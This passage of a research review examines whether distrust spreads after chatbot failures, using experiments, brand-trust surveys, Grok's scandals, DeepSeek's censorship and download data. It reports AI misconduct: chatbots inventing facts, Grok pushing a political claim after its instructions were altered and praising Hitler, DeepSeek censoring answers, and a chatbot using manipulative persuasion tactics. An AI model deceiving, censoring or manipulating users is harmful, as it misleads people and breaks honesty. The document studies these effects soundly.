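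Biswas and colleagues report that participants in an experiment by Richardson and colleagues were less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed poorly. Biswas and colleagues give no figures, and the experiment concerned poor performance rather than deception.

People report different reactions to chatbot errors. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) is a study of Chinese middle-school students, some of whom had received made-up information from chatbots. After a series of bad answers, the students tended to ask fewer questions of the same kind, but they did not come to distrust the product or AI as a whole. This fits the evidence that distrust can stay limited to the topic, but the students were describing errors, which they may have found easier to forgive than lies.

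In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said false statements invented by AI hadn't changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor loss of trust, and 31 percent reported a significant one. Some in the last group apparently hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. One of them now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. A single example can evidently make some people distrust AI answers in general, but we can't tell from these answers how common that is. Two participants said they had reduced their use of AI.

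One experiment measured reliance on several systems after one of them failed, but the participants were AI agents. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had language models play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and trusting a wrong answer could be fatal. After a scripted teammate failed once, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at that teammate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread theirs across the whole team. Opus made 2.1 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when the teammate never failed, but Sonnet's total hardly changed. After two failures in a row, both Claude models also concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed. The failures were wrong answers rather than deception, and how language models treat their teammates doesn't show how people treat chatbots.

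Researchers could adapt the first experiment by Jones and colleagues to test directly whether distrust of one assistant spreads to another. In the original, the first four conversations gave the assistant a good or bad record, and the fifth showed how much participants still relied on it. Researchers could replace the assistant with another company's before the fifth conversation. They could also tell one group that the first assistant had misled them on purpose and another that it had made honest mistakes.

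Such a test would need more than the 123 people in the original experiment. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw the correct answers followed the helpful assistant 46 percentage points more often than the unhelpful one. If a quarter of that gap carried over to the new assistant, detecting that difference would take nearly 300 people in each group.

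## Surveys and usage since 2025

Most of the experiments recorded how people judged AI systems minutes after they learned of a failure. Surveys and usage figures cover real brands over months or years, so they could show whether distrust lasts and whether it changes what people do. But news doesn't reach people at random, so researchers have to infer its effect from which brands gain or lose trust and when.

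After a public scandal at one company, each kind of distrust predicts a different pattern.

| | The offender | Other brands from its country | Brands from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-level distrust | Falls | Steady or rising | Steady or rising |
| Country-level distrust | Falls | Falling | Steady or rising |
| Category-level distrust | Falls | Falling | Falling |

In all three patterns, the change in trust should start soon after the news, and trust in companies outside AI should stay about the same. To tell the patterns apart, a survey has to measure trust in several brands from the offender's country and several from elsewhere, both before and after the scandal.

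Most brand surveys report net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. This number depends on how many people have an opinion of the brand. Suppose 10 percent of people trust a brand, 5 percent distrust it and the rest don't know it, so its net trust is +5. If twice as many people come to know the brand and opinions split in the same proportions, its net trust rises to +10, although nobody who already had an opinion has changed it. Publicity can similarly lower the net trust of an unpopular brand.

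### The Reuters Institute's surveys

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 12,000 people online in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US between June 5 and July 15, 2025. The table gives averages across the six countries.

| System | Trust it (%) | Net trust (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 | +12 |
| Gemini | 18 | +7 |
| Copilot | 12 | +5 |
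| Meta AI | 12 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | below 10 | −4 |

Only about 20 percent of people had heard of DeepSeek. If they were the only ones who gave an opinion of it, the share of them who distrusted it was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who trusted it.

Censorship may be one reason for DeepSeek's score, but these figures can't show that. Meta AI had the same score, and its American maker is under no comparable censorship law. Several governments had also banned DeepSeek from official devices because it stores data in China. And opinions differed between countries, although DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen presumably did not. DeepSeek's net trust was +3 in Argentina, while in the UK more people distrusted than trusted even ChatGPT.

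The institute repeated the survey in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Felix Simon, one of the researchers, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that weekly use of AI systems such as ChatGPT rose from 34 to 51 percent in the six original countries. Of the people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75 percent trusted the answers and a small minority distrusted them.

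Figures on trust among chatbot users leave out people who have stopped using chatbots, so they can rise because distrustful users leave. If 70 of 100 users trust a chatbot and 10 who distrust it leave, the share of users who trust it rises from 70 to 78 percent. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a separate survey, 44 percent of users trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to use them, and using them may also build trust.

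Trust also isn't the main reason people use AI. When Simon and his colleagues asked about reasons, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent chose more reliable information. A scandal could therefore lower trust a good deal before it reduced use. Weekly users can also compare systems, since they have about two each, according to fg-zettelkasten (2026), a research-notes website that summarized the survey.

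News may be an exception to the general growth in AI use. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide between 2025 and 2026, but Press Gazette reports that it did not rise in the UK or the US. Over roughly the same period, weekly use of AI for any purpose in the US rose from 36 to 49 percent. Americans may distrust AI on current events in particular, or they may just be content with their current news sources.

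The 2026 survey ran from August 14 to September 28, according to the same summary, and ended the day before America.gov launched. It can serve as a baseline for measuring how the chatbot's refusals affected trust, but it can't show the effect itself. The summary also reports that people were pessimistic about how governments and politicians would use AI, mainly because they thought them dishonest, but optimistic about how AI companies would use it. People who already expect governments to be dishonest might take a misleading government chatbot as further evidence of that dishonesty and think no worse of ChatGPT.

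### Ten AI brands in the United States

The best published figures on changes in trust come from Morning Consult, a company that surveys people daily about thousands of brands. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares Americans' trust in ten AI brands in April 2025 and April 2026. The current trust levels in the table come from the published shares of people who trusted and distrusted each brand.

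| Brand | Change in net trust over the year (points) | Net trust, March and April 2026 | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | +23 | 47 |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | +8 | 73 |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | not given | not given |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | +21 | 47 |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | 0 | 68 |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | +9 | 44 |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | +6 | 64 |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | +8 | 32 |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | +8 | 68 |
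| xAI | −5.5 | −2 | 80 |

Seven of the ten brands lost net trust, but several of the changes are too small to be good evidence of distrust in AI generally. Morning Consult gets between 700 and 5,000 answers a month for each brand in each country. Even with 5,000 answers, chance could move a brand's net trust by 2 or 3 points between one April and the next. The losses for Copilot, DeepSeek and OpenAI are within that range. The loss for xAI is larger than chance would usually produce, even with only 700 answers.

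Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", which isn't the same as believing a chatbot's answers. The results also depend on whether the question names the product or the company. ChatGPT had a net trust of +18 in the US, twice that of OpenAI, which makes it. Some people evidently like the product more than the company or know only the product.

The figures can't separate distrust of Chinese AI in general from distrust of DeepSeek, because DeepSeek is the only Chinese brand among the ten. If Americans had turned against Chinese systems as a group, Kimi and Qwen should have lost trust too, but Laughlin gives no figures for either. DeepSeek's small fall over the year may also understate the damage censorship did to its reputation. The comparison begins in April 2025, about three months after the model R1 made the company famous and journalists began testing its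 answers on Tiananmen, so much of the damage may already have happened.

Responses to a separate question show distrust of AI in general more clearly. In August 2025, 27 percent of Americans said they did not trust AI at all, and in a May 2026 survey of 1,048 adults, 36 percent said so. Yet the share who used chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026. Distrust of AI in general can therefore grow while more people use it, although those who lost trust may not be the new users.

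Lies by chatbots are only one possible reason. Laughlin also mentions layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The most common complaint about AI companies, which 39 percent of people chose from a list, was that their products had been used to spread misinformation or fake content. That complaint covers people who use AI to deceive others as well as any chatbot that deceives its own users.

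The loss of trust also differed by party. Average net trust in the ten brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Members of both parties should have become warier if people were simply learning that chatbots mislead them. The gap may reflect opinions of the companies' leaders or of the Trump administration's support for AI, though Democrats and Republicans may also have seen different news.

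Trust mostly rose outside the US. In a comparison of 15 countries over the same year, ChatGPT lost net trust only in the US, Canada and Australia, while Gemini gained in all 15, by as much as 31 points in Vietnam. So whatever lowered trust in the US did not lower it worldwide. Because Gemini also gained abroad, its 6-point rise in the US probably did not come mainly from people abandoning an American rival after a scandal. Google's reputation probably helped, since Google Search was the most trusted brand of any kind in Japan, where Gemini's net trust rose quickly.

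### Grok's scandals

The brand that lost the most net trust, xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, a chatbot that posts publicly on the social network X. Four episodes fell between the two measurements:

- In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions.
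- In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks.
- In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok after it accused the US and Israel of genocide in Gaza, an episode that ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* mentions.
- In January 2026, several governments took action after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children.

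The first episode comes closest to deception because someone had apparently altered Grok's instructions to push a political claim. The others were offensive, embarrassing or harmful, but a user could be appalled by all of them without concluding that Grok gives deceptive answers about facts.

Two measurements a year apart can't show which of these episodes mattered, even if together they caused all of xAI's loss. Musk's political activities also made news during the year and could have changed opinions of his company. Morning Consult asked about xAI, a name that many people who had heard of Grok may not have recognized. Four in five people had no opinion of the company even in 2026. Some of those who distrusted it may have first heard of it through a scandal and so never have trusted it.

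The timing is some evidence against a large spillover to other brands. The average net trust of the ten brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust was therefore higher in October than before the press covered DeepSeek's censorship and before Grok's first three episodes. If those scandals made Americans distrust AI as a whole, something else raised trust by more. That is possible, since AI brands were becoming better known and many people were trying chatbots for the first time. The decline began only in the autumn, months after Grok praised Hitler, although the January episode could have contributed to it.

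A spillover ratio calculated from these figures would mean very little, because it would attribute all the other brands' changes to Grok even though each company had its own good and bad news during the year. If xAI is treated as the offender, it lost 5.5 points and the other nine brands lost an average of 1, a ratio of about 0.17. The ratio would be 0.33 without Gemini and 0.98 for Perplexity alone. For Gemini alone it would be −1.09, which would look like a very strong contrast effect.

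Since Morning Consult asks its questions every day, it could compare the weeks just before and just after each scandal. This would rule out slower causes such as layoffs, but it might still miss any spillover. *The AI Double Standard* found, in its experiment on AIs in general, that the effect on other AIs was 0.39 times the effect on the AI at fault. If the same ratio applied here, a scandal that lowered xAI's score by 5.5 points would lower other brands' scores by about 2. With 5,000 answers a month, a comparison of one month with the next has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it is about 4 points or more. Averaging several brands or asking the same people twice would make smaller changes easier to detect.

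The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey can't show whether Grok's posts about Hitler reduced trust in AI answers in general. The posts appeared on July 8, a week before the end of nearly six weeks of fieldwork, so many participants had probably answered before then.

### Where the DeepSeek download figures come from

A fall in use after reports of censorship might show distrust of Chinese AI more directly than a survey would. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that estimated downloads of DeepSeek's app fell steeply, from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first six months of 2026. IANS took the figures from an East Asia Forum article and does not name the company that made the estimates.

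The comparison exaggerates the fall because it measures a full year against half a year. If downloads continued at the same rate, the 2026 total would be 70 million, a fall of 59 percent instead of 80. Quarterly estimates that Click Vision credits to Business of Apps, a publisher of app statistics, show when the fall happened.

| Quarter | DeepSeek downloads (millions) |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 83 |
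| April to June 2025 | 39 |
| July to September 2025 | 20 |
| October to December 2025 | 18 |
| January to March 2026 | 13 |

These add up to 160 million for 2025, not 171 million, so the two sets of figures probably come from different estimates or from different versions of the same estimate. If they are roughly comparable, downloads fell only slightly, from about 38 million in the second half of 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of the decline happened in the first few months after the app's widely publicized launch.

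Downloads of many popular apps fall after launch, partly because the people most interested already have them. Download figures also include people who delete the app the next day, but exclude those who downloaded it a year ago and still use it daily.

DeepSeek's decline in China is the best reason to doubt that distrust over censorship explains much of its wider decline. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* cites the data company QuestMobile, which found that average monthly downloads had dropped by more than 72 percent from 81 million in the first quarter of 2025. Chinese users already live with censorship, and the main domestic alternatives to DeepSeek are under the same rules. The newspaper instead links the decline to complaints about quality and the delay of DeepSeek's next model, R2.

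QuestMobile's figure also shows how uncertain these estimates are. At 81 million a month, Chinese downloads alone would be nearly three times the worldwide total in Click Vision's table for the same quarter. One likely reason is that Google's app store doesn't operate in mainland China, so an estimate based on the Apple and Google stores would leave out most Android phones there.

Du and Luo (2026), in *AI App月报*, a monthly review of Chinese AI apps in The Beijing News, report that DeepSeek had 139 million monthly active users in July 2026, 15.9 percent fewer than in June but about as many as at the start of the year. Kimi's users rose 62 percent that month, to 42 million, after its maker released a new model. Kimi is also subject to Chinese censorship, so its gain is more likely due to the model's quality or publicity than to any difference in honesty.

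DeepSeek lost downloads while use of AI apps as a whole was growing rapidly. QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps in China in May 2026, up 85 percent in a year, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). Sensor Tower, a data company, expected people worldwide to spend about 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, roughly twice as many as a year earlier, according to Ifeng's *数据机构* (2026), a Chinese news article on ChatGPT's market share.

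According to Ifeng's article, ChatGPT had 46 percent of the market at the end of May 2026, Gemini had 28 percent and Claude had 10 percent, while DeepSeek and Grok each had less than 5 percent. But these shares appear to leave out much of the use in China, where Du and Luo report that the chatbot Doubao has 529 million monthly users. That would put Doubao well ahead of Claude, which Sensor Tower ranks third with 245 million.

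### Developers and people who ask for facts

The ChinaFile article describes demand for Chinese models as strong. Its evidence comes mostly from software developers, businesses and online enthusiasts, who have different needs from someone asking a chatbot about history. A company that uses Alibaba's model to answer customers' questions about their orders doesn't need it to be truthful about Tiananmen. One user in a DeepSeek forum told others to stop asking it political questions because they already knew it censored the answers.

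Figures on developers support ChinaFile's account. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models made up 44 percent of downloads of popular new open models in 2025 and American ones 28 percent, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, reports a similar lead on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models there passed American ones in the amount of text processed in February 2026, and by July they were processing more than four times as much. Cheng attributes the shift to price.

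Neither site represents all business use. IANS reports that most large companies buy directly from American providers or use the big American cloud services, where Chinese models are much less common. Text volume can also be a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one program running all night may process more text than thousands of people asking questions.

Developers can also avoid some of the risks that deter other people. They can run an open model on their own machines, which keeps their data out of China, and they can change its answers. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity offered a version that it said no longer censored political subjects, although researchers have found that some bias from training is hard to remove.

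Developers could therefore be using Chinese models while completely distrusting them on politics. Still, their adoption of the models counts against the idea that people who know about the censorship reject such a model for every purpose. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago thinks developers should worry about more than politics. She told ChinaFile that censorship also shapes what a model learns in training, so false information can get into its answers on other subjects.

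Developers chose the model for these businesses, and the customers usually don't know which one is answering them. The customers' use of it therefore isn't evidence that the public trusts Chinese AI.

People outside China who choose their own chatbot mostly choose American ones, according to IANS. This fits country-level distrust, but American chatbots were popular long before DeepSeek's launch and come with widely used products such as Google Search. Distribution also affects DeepSeek's use. *China's DeepSeek*, from the newsletter underreportedchina, finds that people have adopted it most in authoritarian countries and cites reporting that links its spread to the Chinese phone maker Huawei. People who use the assistant that came with their phone may never have considered whether to trust it.

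To find out whether censorship drives people away, researchers would need to follow people who use chatbots to look things up, record which of them notice that an answer is censored, and see where they ask their next question. Data on app downloads and developer traffic don't include this information.

### Trust in a chatbot with a Chinese label

An experiment can separate the effect of a chatbot's nationality from the effects of its quality, price and availability. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) described a new AI model to 403 Americans from a sample matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Some read about DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others about ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both names were invented, and all the participants talked to the American model GPT-4o.

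Before the conversation, participants rated how much they trusted the system to be competent and work well (functionality trust), and to be sincere and principled and care about its users (human-like trust). The Chinese label modestly lowered human-like trust (d = 0.26, p = 0.009) but made no difference to functionality trust.

The chatbot then argued against each participant's opinion on one of two claims: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. After three rounds, participants had moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's position. Those who thought the chatbot was Chinese moved about as far as the rest. Liu and colleagues could rule out a difference as large as d = 0.28, but they had too few participants to do so for the political claim alone.

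The transcripts are consistent with the ratings. Participants conceded points to both chatbots equally often, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin. After the conversation, they rated the two as similarly objective, although the test narrowly failed to show that the ratings were equivalent.

Nobody in the experiment learned that either chatbot had lied, so the lower human-like trust reflects a prejudice or a prior expectation about Chinese AI. Some participants may have based it on earlier reports about DeepSeek, which would make it partly spillover, but the experiment didn't test that. It does show that Americans can doubt the honesty of a Chinese system they have never used. Researchers who find low trust in a Chinese brand after a scandal therefore can't attribute all of it to the scandal.

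This distrust resembles country-of-origin effects in the car market, except that it didn't affect what people did. Car buyers with a slight doubt can choose another make, but participants had to talk to the chatbot they were given, so the experiment can't show whether the label would have deterred them from choosing it.

The result also suggests that a country label protects people less than evidence of deception does. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, labels naming the chatbot's manipulative tactics removed most of its influence. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but people can act on a label that names a particular trick, whereas "Chinese" gives them only a general reason for suspicion.

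All the participants were American. Most of the regular AI users interviewed in Shanghai preferred Chinese systems, partly because they wanted their data to stay in China, so a foreign label might lower trust there. The subjects the chatbot discussed also matter. Doubts about its honesty might have less effect on an argument about social media, which people can judge from their own experience, than on an answer about who Liu Xiaobo was, which they can't check that way.
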